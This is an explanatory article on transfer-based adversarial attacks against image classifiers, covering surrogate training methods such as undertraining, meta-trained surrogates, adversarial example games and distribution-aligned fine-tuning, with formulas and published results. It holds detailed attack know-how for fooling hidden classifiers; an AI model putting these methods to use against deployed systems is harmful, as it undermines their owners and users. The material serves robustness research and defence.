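# Training and fine-tuning surrogate models to make adversarial examples transfer

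## What does it mean to train a surrogate for transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) named these inputs and, more surprisingly, reported that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools another, even when the second network has a different number of layers or was trained on different images. Researchers call this property transferability.

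Transferability makes it possible to attack a private classifier. The attacker computes adversarial images on their own model, the surrogate, and submits them to the private model, the target. Most research on these transfer attacks leaves the surrogate unchanged and refines the procedure that alters the image. In a smaller body of work, researchers produce a tuned surrogate by training or fine-tuning a model's weights so that images computed on the model transfer more often.

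### The transfer setting

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a typical threat model, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, including their architecture, weights and gradients. The attacker cannot access the target's weights or gradients, and does not query the target while making the adversarial examples. In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) add that the attacker may have the dataset used to train the target and some ready-made classifiers, which is realistic for public image collections.

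The attacker in this setting may not query the target, unlike in an older setting. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns and trains a substitute on them. On handwritten digits, one such substitute gave the same label as the target for 89.28% of samples. With query access, an attacker can measure how well the substitute imitates the target and keep improving it, but this measurement is impossible without queries.

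### Attacks and how to score them

An attack may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common choice is ε = 16/255, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this budget as the standard for its benchmark of transfer attacks.

The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss L with respect to each pixel of the image x. Its sign at a pixel gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss on the true label y. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this. It moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step:

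x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes together shift its output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each update is

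xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the budget. The name I-FGSM refers to essentially the same procedure. MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, adds a running total of past gradients, with a decay factor μ:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

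Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps any one step from dominating the sum. Taking T steps of size α = ε/T keeps the total perturbation within the budget ε.

These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label, and the plus sign before α becomes a minus. Targeted transfer is harder, and Wang and colleagues run targeted attacks for 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

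The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Papers differ on which images they count. The benchmark's formula doesn't require the target to classify the clean image correctly, so the target's ordinary mistakes would add to the score. Qin and colleagues attack only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires both the surrogate and the target to classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the altered one. Some papers instead report the target's remaining accuracy, where lower is better for the attacker.

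### Why an example transfers

A first-order estimate, set out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), explains much of the phenomenon. Write h for the target's input gradient and g for the surrogate's. Near the clean image the target's loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ changes it by about the sum over pixels of δᵢhᵢ. One signed step on the surrogate sets δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which gives

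change in the target's loss ≈ ε · Σᵢ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Suppose an image has three pixels and the target's gradient is (3, −2, 1). If the surrogate's gradient has the signs (+, −, −), the change is ε(3 + 2 − 1) = 4ε. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would use the signs (+, −, +) and gain 6ε, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve to first order. The surrogate has the wrong sign for one pixel in three but still achieves two-thirds of the maximum change, because the target's gradient is small at that pixel. If the wrong sign were on the first pixel instead, the change would be zero.

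So for a single signed step, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, and each sign counts in proportion to the size of the target's gradient at that pixel. When the budget limits Euclidean distance rather than the change per pixel, the step achieves a share of the best possible damage equal to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is why cosine similarity is commonly used to measure how well a surrogate matches a target.

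The estimate is reliable for small perturbations, or where the loss surface has little curvature. An attack of ten steps can leave that region and climb toward a peak in the surrogate's loss that the target may not have. Dong and colleagues measured this with Inception v3, a convolutional neural network (CNN), as the surrogate and the related Inception v4 as the target. A single FGSM step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image, but the target on only 22.8%. Adding momentum raised the target's rate to 48.8% while still fooling the surrogate on every image.

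Even with better attacks, adversarial examples still succeed less often on other models than on the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a CNN, succeeded on 99.9% of images against ResNet-50 itself and on 57.9% against VGG-16, an older CNN. It succeeded on 14.5% against a vision transformer (ViT), the other main family of image classifiers.

### The objective, and why it needs a stand-in

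The aim of training for transfer follows directly. Let A(θ, x, y) be the adversarial example that some attack produces on a surrogate with weights θ, and let G be a target drawn from the hidden models the attacker might face. The ideal surrogate solves

maximize over θ: E over G and (x, y) of [ L_G( A(θ, x, y), y ) ]

In words, choose the weights so that examples crafted on them cause the highest average loss in models the attacker has never seen.

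Ordinary training picks θ to minimize the surrogate's own loss on clean images. In contrast, θ affects the transfer objective only through the adversarial examples generated from the surrogate's gradients. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but quite different input gradients, because the ordinary loss doesn't compare gradients between models. Zhang and colleagues found that the data augmentations that gave surrogates the best accuracy on new images also gave the worst transfer.

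Training for transfer and adversarial training, the standard defense, both generate adversarial examples during training. Adversarial training updates a model's weights to lower its own loss on those examples, while training for transfer updates the surrogate's weights so that its adversarial examples raise the loss of other models.

An attacker can't compute the transfer objective because G is unknown. Zhang and colleagues make this difficulty precise with a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the models become smoother, meaning that their gradients change less as the image changes, and as the surrogate's gradients become more similar to the target's. An attacker can measure the surrogate's smoothness without access to the target, but can't measure or optimize the surrogate's similarity to a hidden target. Every method therefore has to substitute something available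 for the unknown targets, and its success depends on how similar the substitute is to them.

### What counts as tuning the surrogate

Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories, and most of these don't change the surrogate's weights. Gradient-based attacks such as MI-FGSM change how each step updates the image. Input transformations change the image before each gradient computation, such as by randomly resizing and padding it. Some attacks replace the loss with one defined on the surrogate's inner layers, and others combine several surrogates. Generation-based attacks train a network, separate from the surrogate, to output perturbations.

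Model-related attacks are the easiest to confuse with tuning. For example, the skip gradient method changes the backward pass, which computes the gradient, so that it emphasizes gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections. The network's weights and predictions stay the same. Tuning changes the weights, which alters both predictions and gradients, and produces an ordinary classifier on which any attack can run.

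The two approaches can be combined. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) applied nine existing techniques to a surrogate trained in a different way, and success rates rose for all nine, by between 0.4 and 35.5 percentage points. Comparing a tuned surrogate under a plain attack with a standard surrogate under an elaborate one does not isolate the effect of tuning, because both the surrogate and the attack differ. The two approaches are becoming less distinct in recent work. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) makes the surrogate's weights one of the variables of the attack, together with the perturbation and its starting point.

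### Undertrained surrogates

Evidence that some surrogates are better than others dates from the discovery of transferability. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues crafted examples on a very strongly regularized linear classifier of handwritten digits. These caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in two small neural networks, while examples crafted on either network fooled the other at most 20.3% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the linear classifier's examples were more than twice as distorted, but even larger random noise caused error rates of at most 5% in those networks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* removed this confound by comparing surrogates at a fixed perturbation budget. For each learning algorithm, the simpler, more regularized version was on average the better surrogate, even when it had only a fifth of the training data.

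For deep networks, however, most effort still went into the attack. As of 2020, the strongest no-query method was the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which takes a finished adversarial example and enlarges its effect on one inner layer of the surrogate. Researchers also commonly assumed, following Mądry and colleagues, that the worst case for a defender was an attacker whose surrogate shared the target's architecture and training procedure.

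Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, challenged both ideas simply by stopping the surrogate's training early. They reasoned that a good surrogate should capture what is general in the data while keeping a simple decision boundary, so that the attack meets fewer peaks specific to that model. They called a model undertrained if it had a higher validation loss than the fully trained model and had gone through fewer training steps. The second condition excludes models that have overfitted by training for too long.

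They trained five CNN architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), and saved the weights after each one. They then ran attacks with ε = 0.05, about 13/255, on every other saved version and tested the results on separately trained targets of the same five architectures. They did the same on ImageNet, which has over a million larger images in a thousand classes. The table gives each target's accuracy, in percent, after MI-FGSM attacks from a ResNet18 surrogate.

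| Target | CIFAR-10, fully trained surrogate | CIFAR-10, undertrained surrogate | ImageNet, fully trained surrogate | ImageNet, undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.63 | 2.23 | 4.43 | 2.06 |
| SENet18 | 16.00 | 2.23 | 5.49 | 2.33 |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.76 | 2.74 | 15.59 | 11.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 26.64 | 5.62 | 24.14 | 18.33 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.87 | 2.24 | 15.10 | 12.55 |

On CIFAR-10, plain MI-FGSM on the undertrained model also beat ILA on the fully trained one, which left targets with 9.42% to 17.09% accuracy, depending on the version. Gains on ImageNet were smaller and varied with the surrogate. Undertraining helped DenseNet121 most, cutting a ResNet18 target's accuracy from 17.08% to 5.31%. It barely helped MobileNetV2, whose undertrained version was clearly worse against two of the five targets.

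Miller and Vosoughi concluded that an undertrained surrogate of a different architecture can do more harm than a surrogate of the target's own architecture, so the latter is not the worst case. Their ImageNet results only partly support this. For four of the five targets, a fully trained surrogate of the same architecture did more damage than any undertrained surrogate of a different one, though for GoogLeNet the margin was a tenth of a point. The narrower claim that, within one architecture, the fully trained model is usually not the best surrogate holds up well.

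The published figures come from the best intermediate epoch, which an attacker without queries cannot identify by testing on the hidden target. Miller and Vosoughi respond that the best epoch was the same across targets for all but one of the attacks, so the attacker can find it by testing on other models. The effect disappeared when both surrogate and target were ResNet18 models with adversarial training strong enough to resist iterative attacks.

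The authors explained this by the two quantities in the theory above, gradient similarity and curvature. Gradient similarity to the targets rose sharply after epoch 30, and the curvature of the loss surface was lowest near the best epoch for every architecture except MobileNetV2. A regression on similarity, curvature and which surrogate was used accounted for 68% of the variation in post-attack accuracy. Similarity alone did not explain the results, because in many cases it stayed high while transfer got worse.

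Epoch 30 was also when their schedule cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of ten. Gubri and colleagues later showed that this was probably no coincidence. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cuts at epochs 50 and 100, and for each of ten targets the best surrogate came between epochs 51 and 55. The peak in transfer moved when they moved the cut, and disappeared when they kept the learning rate constant. Stopping early thus seems to help because it ends training just after the cut, before the weights move into a sharp, narrow region of the loss.

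In the same experiments, one surrogate was trained on data containing mostly brittle features. Its adversarial examples transferred better at first and then worse as training continued, just as the other surrogates' did. This counts against a popular alternative explanation, that networks first learn robust features, which transfer well, and only later learn brittle ones. If that were right, this surrogate's examples should have transferred better the longer it trained.

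Early stopping helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At ε = 4/255, it raised the average attack success rate from 56.06% to 70.16% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.81% to 19.97% on ImageNet. Against the two vision transformers among the ImageNet targets, the success rate stayed low throughout training, with no peak at which to stop.

### Stand-ins for the unknown targets

In undertraining, the attacker takes the checkpoints from one ordinary training run and keeps the one whose adversarial examples transfer best to some test models. Later methods instead use a stand-in to decide how to change the weights.

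The most literal stand-in for the unknown targets is a set of other classifiers. Qin and colleagues replace the average over unknown targets with the summed loss of several fixed models, here called training models, and adjust the surrogate until examples crafted on it raise that sum. A second stand-in is the data distribution. The targets all learned from similar images, so if the surrogate's gradients follow that distribution, they may point in a direction the targets share. A third is a single additional network, a witness model, which is trained independently of the surrogate and which the surrogate then learns to imitate. A fourth option uses no outside model and tunes the surrogate on its own adversarial examples.

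## How is a surrogate meta-trained against a set of other models?

In the Meta-Transfer Attack, Qin and colleagues train a surrogate by repeatedly attacking it and measuring how badly the resulting images mislead other classifiers. They call the trained network a Meta-Surrogate Model. The name refers to meta-learning, in which an outer training loop improves a model according to how well an inner procedure, here an adversarial attack, works on it.

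The attacker needs at least one ready-made classifier to serve as a training model. The hidden targets play no part in the training.

### The two-level objective

With A(θ, x, y) still standing for the adversarial example made on the surrogate, and Lᵢ for the loss of the i-th training model, the surrogate's weights should solve

maximize over θ: E over (x, y) of [ Σᵢ Lᵢ( A(θ, x, y), y ) ]

This is the ideal transfer objective with the unknown targets replaced by known models. It has two levels because the attack A is itself an optimization. On the inner level, the attack changes the image to raise the surrogate's loss. On the outer level, training changes the surrogate's weights so that the resulting image raises the known models' losses.

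Neither the surrogate's own accuracy nor the attack's success on the surrogate appears in this objective.

If there is only one training model and the surrogate has the same architecture, the surrogate could copy its weights, and attacking the surrogate would be the same as attacking the training model directly. A direct attack of several steps already fools an ordinary model almost every time, so meta-training can add little on the training model itself. Any extra transfer to the hidden targets has to come from something outside the objective, such as a different surrogate architecture or the path training takes. With several training models, copying one of them is not enough, because the images must mislead all of them.

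### Training through the attack

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and run several attack steps on the surrogate, keeping a record of every calculation.
2. Feed the altered images to all the training models and add up their losses on the true labels.
3. Work backward through the training models and then through the attack steps, to find how each of the surrogate's weights affected that sum.
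4. Move the surrogate's weights in the direction that raises the sum.

The third step fails with standard PGD because of the sign function. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at some pixel is 0.30, and a small change to the weights would make it 0.31. The sign is +1 in both cases, so the attack produces the same image and the training models' losses don't change. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. It therefore provides no information about how to change the weights, even if a slightly larger change would flip the sign and improve the attack.

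The chain rule shows where the problem lies. Write g for the surrogate's input gradient and N for whatever function turns g into a step, so that a one-step attack gives x′ = x + α · N(g). Write h for the training model's input gradient at x′. Then

change in the training model's loss per change in θ = α · hᵀ · N′(g) · ∂g/∂θ

If N is the sign function, N′(g) is zero and so is the whole product. Training needs a function N with a useful derivative.

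The last factor, ∂g/∂θ, is a second derivative, because g is itself the derivative of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels. It measures how g changes with the weights, which ordinary training never needs to compute. It is nonzero even for a very simple surrogate. If the loss is w · x, the input gradient is w, so changing a weight changes the gradient by the same amount.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for a network with a million weights, the full table of second derivatives would have about three billion entries. Standard software computes only the table's product with the vector that precedes it in the formula, to avoid building the whole table.

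When the attack takes more than one step, the surrogate's weights also have an indirect effect, because they change where the first step moves the image, and the surrogate's gradient is different at the new position. The backward pass has to follow this effect through all the later steps, which also brings in second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Researchers call this unrolling the attack. Memory use grows with the number of steps because the software must keep the calculations from each one.

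### Customized PGD

Qin and colleagues replace the sign function during training with a sum of three terms. They call the resulting attack Customized PGD. Leaving out constants, its step direction is

g / ‖g‖₁ + γ₁ · arctan(g / s) + γ₂ · sign(g)

where s sets the scale of the gradient, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The first term divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. The second uses the arctangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and levels off for large values, so it behaves like a softened sign function. Both terms let derivatives through. The third term does not, but it brings the image closer to where a signed attack would take it, so the other terms' derivatives apply to more realistic images.

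The first term is not enough on its own, even though it is smooth almost everywhere and keeps the signs of the gradient. A made-up example, not from the paper, shows why. It uses a three-pixel image and a linear training model whose input gradient is (3, 2, 1). The table compares four possible surrogate gradients. Each entry is the increase in the training model's loss when the attack uses only that column's kind of step, with step size 1. In the arctan column, s is the average absolute value of the surrogate's gradient.

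| Surrogate's gradient | L1-normalized step | Arctan step | Signed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 2.33 | 4.98 | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 4.71 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3 |
| (100, −1, −1) | 2.91 | 3.64 | 0 |

The L1-normalized step has a fixed total size to divide among the pixels, so it is most effective when all of it goes to the first pixel, where the training model is most sensitive. Under this measure, a surrogate with the gradient (100, −1, −1) beats one that exactly matches the training model's gradient of (3, 2, 1). But a signed attack moves every pixel by the same amount, however small the gradient there. With that surrogate, it gains 3 from the first pixel and loses 2 and 1 on the others, for a total of zero.

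The arctan step ranks the surrogates much more like the signed step does. Because arctan levels off, increasing the first pixel's gradient further brings little benefit, while getting the right sign on the other pixels still helps. The similarity matters because the attacker runs an ordinary signed attack, such as PGD, on the finished surrogate.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect, fits this explanation. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, removing the arctan term cut the success rate against MobileNet-V3, a small CNN designed for phones, from 91.8% to 70.0%. The term is therefore important to the method, but the drop alone does not show that the surrogate's gradient had become concentrated on a few pixels, since removing the term also changes the size of the training attack's steps.

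The number of unrolled steps also affected transfer, which was best with seven. This may be because a very short attack doesn't closely resemble the one the attacker will eventually run, while a long one makes the derivatives harder to use because they pass through more steps.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main CIFAR-10 test, Qin and colleagues used eight training models and eight separate targets, with ε = 15/255. The 91.8% success rate against MobileNet-V3 comes from this test. The strongest baseline reached 90.8% on that target, only one percentage point below the Meta-Surrogate Model. The paper's text emphasizes relative gains over a fairly weak baseline, and these can sound larger than they are, since a rise from 50% to 60% is a relative gain of 20%.

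That baseline also learns its attack, in a different way. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games* (AEG), train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation within the budget. They train it against a classifier that is learning at the same time. The generator g tries to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier f tries to label the altered images correctly:

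maximize over g, minimize over f: E [ L( f( g(x, y, z) ), y ) ]

Here z is a random input that lets the generator produce different perturbations for the same image. In the Meta-Transfer Attack, the training models are frozen, so the surrogate can exploit weaknesses that only those models have. In AEG, the classifier can learn to correct a weakness once the generator starts to exploit it, so the generator has to find perturbations that are hard for any classifier of that type to resist.

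Bose and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this game has an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The generator at that point is the best possible attack against the hardest-to-fool classifier in the class. The proof requires a generator that can represent any allowed perturbation and a convex class of classifiers, meaning that any weighted average of two classifiers in the class also belongs to it. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet the second condition, but neural networks with a fixed architecture do not, so the result motivates the method but does not cover the networks used in the experiments.

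For linear classifiers with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the solution has a simple form. Provided the weights w* below are all nonzero, the best generator is

x′ = x − y · ε · sign(w*)

where w* minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−y · w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). This is a single signed step on one particular linear classifier. The extra term ε‖w‖₁ is what an attacker with budget ε could take away from that classifier's margin, so w* belongs to the classifier trained to withstand the attack. In this small case, then, an ideal surrogate exists and the attacker can compute it without knowing the target. The formula also gives some theoretical support to the older finding that strongly regularized linear models make good surrogates, because ε‖w‖₁ acts as a form of regularization.

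In practice, Bose and colleagues add a second term to the game, the classifier's loss on clean images, and found that they needed it to get the strongest attacks. Without it, the classifier could become unlike deployed models, which perform well on clean images. The Meta-Transfer Attack doesn't need a similar term for its training models, because they have already learned to classify clean images and stay fixed.

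The AEG paper's own CIFAR-10 tests use ε = 0.03125 (about 8/255), roughly half of Qin and colleagues' budget. The table shows error rates in percent, averaged over five target architectures, for attacks built with one classifier of the architecture on the left. DI-Attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients, was the best baseline.

| Attacker's classifier | MI-FGSM | DI-Attack | AEG | AEG's gain over DI-Attack, in points | Published relative gain |
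|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 7.6 | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 92.4 | 24.3 | 36.2% |
| VGG-16 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 29.8 | 44.0% |

The rates somewhat overstate every attack's success, because they include the targets' mistakes on clean images, which range from 6.8% to 13.1% depending on the architecture. The five targets also include new copies of the attacker's own architecture. Even so, AEG did about equally well with all three classifiers, while DI-Attack's average varied by 20 points. When Bose and colleagues instead gave the attacker the target's architecture but different training data, AEG's advantage over DI-Attack shrank to 3 points (87.0% against 84.0%).

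A learned attack was thus already very effective on CIFAR-10 before the Meta-Surrogate Model, and the one-point difference on MobileNet-V3 is weak evidence about whether training a surrogate or a generator is better. A trained generator makes an adversarial example in one pass, without computing gradients, but its last layer fixes the budget. A surrogate needs a new attack for each image, but the attacker can choose the attack and the budget after training. Bose and colleagues also call scaling their method to larger datasets such as ImageNet a major challenge, because two networks that train against each other are difficult to optimize. The Meta-Transfer Attack avoids this optimization difficulty by keeping its training models fixed.

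### Results on ImageNet

Qin and colleagues trained Meta-Surrogate Models for ImageNet with either one or several training models. With only one, the method could do much worse than an existing attack that requires no meta-training. When the training model was Inception-ResNet-v2, a large CNN, attacks made with the surrogate succeeded against Inception-v3 only 44.7% of the time. The existing attack, SI-N-PGD, is a version of PGD that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image and adds a form of momentum. It succeeded 78.2% of the time.

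The failure is surprising because Inception-v3 belongs to the same family of architectures as the training model, yet the attack transferred to it less well than it did without any tuning. Changing the surrogate's architecture recovered part of the loss. This suggests that some surrogates are hard to train to produce gradients that work on a particular training model, either because their architecture is unsuited to it or because the two-level training gets stuck.

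So an attacker has to choose both the training models and the surrogate's architecture, and cannot test the choice on the hidden target. The attacker can, however, hold a few known classifiers out of training and measure how well attacks transfer to them. If attacks made on the meta-trained surrogate transfer worse than attacks made on an ordinary model, the attacker can discard the surrogate. This test would catch a failure as large as the one with Inception-ResNet-v2, provided the held-out classifiers resemble the target.

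Qin and colleagues published the paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2023, repeating in the abstract their preprint's claim of much higher success rates than existing methods. The improvement was more modest in an independent benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where a released Meta-Surrogate Model averaged 47.0% across thirteen models and defenses, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50.

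### Other uses of meta-learning in attacks

*Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, 2021) uses meta-learning to update the perturbation, without changing the models' weights. It repeatedly draws several models from a collection, attacks some of them as if the attacker had full access, then tests the result on another as if it were a hidden target. It uses both steps to improve the direction of the perturbation. Like the Meta-Transfer Attack, this simulates transfer from a known model to an unknown one, but it produces an adversarial image instead of a reusable Meta-Surrogate Model, so the attacker has to repeat the process for each new image.

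*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also applies meta-learning while generating the perturbation. The method creates variety by modifying one model, so it doesn't need a large collection of them. It randomly resizes and pads the image and changes how strongly gradients flow through the surrogate's shortcut connections. Each combination of altered data and altered model is a separate task, and the perturbation has to work across many of these tasks.

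In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a generator, treating the attack on each image as a task. Their attacker can query the target and see the probabilities it returns. To save queries, the generator is first trained on a surrogate, then fine-tuned for a few steps on each new image. The attacker also fine-tunes the surrogate so that its outputs match the target's on the same queries. This changes the surrogate's weights, but it requires the target's outputs, which an attacker without queries doesn't have.

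More recent two-level methods skip the separate training phase. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (2024) still uses a stand-in target, called a pseudo-victim, to learn a better starting point for the attack on the surrogate. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* tunes the surrogate during the attack and criticizes earlier meta-learning strategies for relying on several surrogates or specially designed training.

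## How does fine-tuning align a surrogate's gradients with the data distribution?

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), which fine-tunes one ready-made classifier so that its input gradients follow the data distribution. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack, usually PGD, on the tuned surrogate. DRA uses the data distribution to stand in for the target, whereas the Meta-Transfer Attack uses other classifiers.

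### Moving an image out of its class

Classifiers usually label new images from their training distribution correctly and are less reliable on images from outside it. Zhu and colleagues therefore hypothesize that if an untargeted attack moves an image out of its class's distribution, many different models should misclassify it. If a targeted attack moves the image into another class's distribution, many models should assign it that class's label. An ordinary attack only has to move the image across the surrogate's decision boundary, which may lie elsewhere in other models.

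The attacker therefore needs to know which changes make an image less typical of its class. Write p(x|y) for the probability density of images in class y, which is high where such images are common. The score is the gradient of the log density:

s(x, y) = ∇ₓ log p(x|y)

The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a one-pixel image whose value x follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, the score is 1 − x. At x = 3 it equals −2, so it points back toward the class mean.

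Some image generators use the score to make new images, through a procedure called Langevin dynamics:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · s(xₜ, y) + √(2α) · z

Here α is the step size and z is fresh random noise. With very small steps and enough of them, the result is a random sample from class y. Zhu and colleagues reverse the direction and leave out the noise, so that the image moves away from the class. The step closely resembles an untargeted attack:

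leaving the class: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · ∇ₓ log p(xₜ|y)

ordinary attack: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · ∇ₓ log pθ(y|xₜ)

In the second line, pθ(y|x) is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the label y. The classification loss is −log pθ(y|x), so this step raises the loss, as in PGD but without the sign function or the budget. The two lines differ only in their gradients. If fine-tuning could make the surrogate's gradient equal to the score, an ordinary attack on the surrogate would also move the image out of its class.

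### Deriving the fine-tuning loss

Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch by the average squared distance between the two gradients, which they call DCG. Writing u for ∇ₓ log pθ(y|x) and s for the score, it is

DCG = E‖u − s‖² = E‖u‖² − 2 · E[u · s] + E‖s‖²

The average runs over real images and their true labels. The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights, so it doesn't affect training. The first term is easy to compute, but the middle term is hard because it contains the unknown score.

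A technique called score matching removes the unknown part through integration by parts. The score is the derivative of the density divided by the density itself, so averaging over the density cancels the division. With a single pixel,

E[u · s] = ∫ u(x) · p′(x) dx = −∫ u′(x) · p(x) dx = −E[u′(x)]

Integration by parts also produces a boundary term, u(x) · p(x) at the two ends of the range. It vanishes if the density falls to zero far from the data. Real images fit this assumption only loosely, because pixel values stop at 0 and 1 and many photographs contain pixels that are exactly 0 or 1.

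With many pixels, the same step applies to each one, and the results add up to the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of log pθ(y|x) with respect to the pixels, and its trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Substituting this into the distance gives the DCG loss:

L_DCG = E‖u‖² + 2 · E[tr(H)]

The objective no longer contains the unknown density, so the attacker can compute it from labeled images and the surrogate. The first term favors small gradients at real images. The second favors negative curvature, where changing a pixel in either direction lowers the surrogate's confidence in the true label. Together they favor a surrogate whose confidence peaks at real images, much as the density of a class peaks at its typical members.

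Computing the trace exactly would be too slow, since the number of backward passes grows with the number of pixel values, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Zhu and colleagues estimate it with Hutchinson's method, which uses a random vector v satisfying E[vvᵀ] = I. For any such vector,

tr(H) = E[vᵀHv]

Suppose an image has two pixels, and its Hessian H has a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two positions. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, vᵀHv equals a + c + 2b half the time and a + c − 2b the other half, so its average is a + c, the trace of H. Software can compute vᵀHv without building H by computing u · v, differentiating it with respect to the pixels, and taking the dot product of the result with v. Zhu and colleagues draw one random vector per image, so each estimate is noisy but correct on average.

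The full objective adds the DCG loss to the ordinary classification loss:

minimize over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ · L_DCG

They set λ = 6 and fine-tune standard pre-trained classifiers for 20 epochs on the ImageNet training set, the same images used for pre-training. Fine-tuning involves no other classifier. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and drops by a factor of ten at epoch 10.

### Can the two gradients match?

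Bayes' rule gives the true probability of a label as p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of images of all classes together. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the pixels removes p(y), which doesn't depend on the image:

∇ₓ log p(y|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The gradient of a perfectly correct classifier is the score of the class minus the score of all images. DRA tries to make this gradient equal to the class score alone, but for a correct classifier the two are equal only where the score of all images is zero. Classifier guidance, an image-generation technique described in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), uses the same identity by adding a classifier's gradient to the score of all images to obtain the score of one class.

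A small example, not from the DRA paper, shows how large the mismatch can be. The images have one pixel each and come from two equally common classes. Pixel values are normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The table gives the gradients for the positive class.

| x | Class score | Score of all images | Correct classifier's gradient |
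|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.238 | 1.762 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.238 | 0.238 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.005 | 0.005 |

Halfway between the classes, the two gradients are equal. At the center of the positive class, the class score is zero, but the classifier's gradient still points away from the negative class. At x = 3, the two gradients have opposite signs, so an untargeted attack using the classifier's gradient would move the pixel left, toward the negative class, while following the class score in reverse would move it right, away from both classes.

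Moving right takes the image out of its class's distribution but would not fool a correct classifier, which would assign the positive class a probability of 99.8% at x = 3 and 99.995% at x = 5. DRA's hypothesis therefore assumes that real classifiers make mistakes where training images are rare. This is plausible for photographs, which have many thousands of dimensions and cover very little of the space of possible pixel values, but it does not follow from the distribution.

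No classifier could match the class scores exactly in this example. Its probability for the positive class would have to fall by 86% between x = 1 and x = 3, as the density of that class does, and its probability for the negative class would have to fall even further. The two probabilities can't both fall, because they must add up to one.

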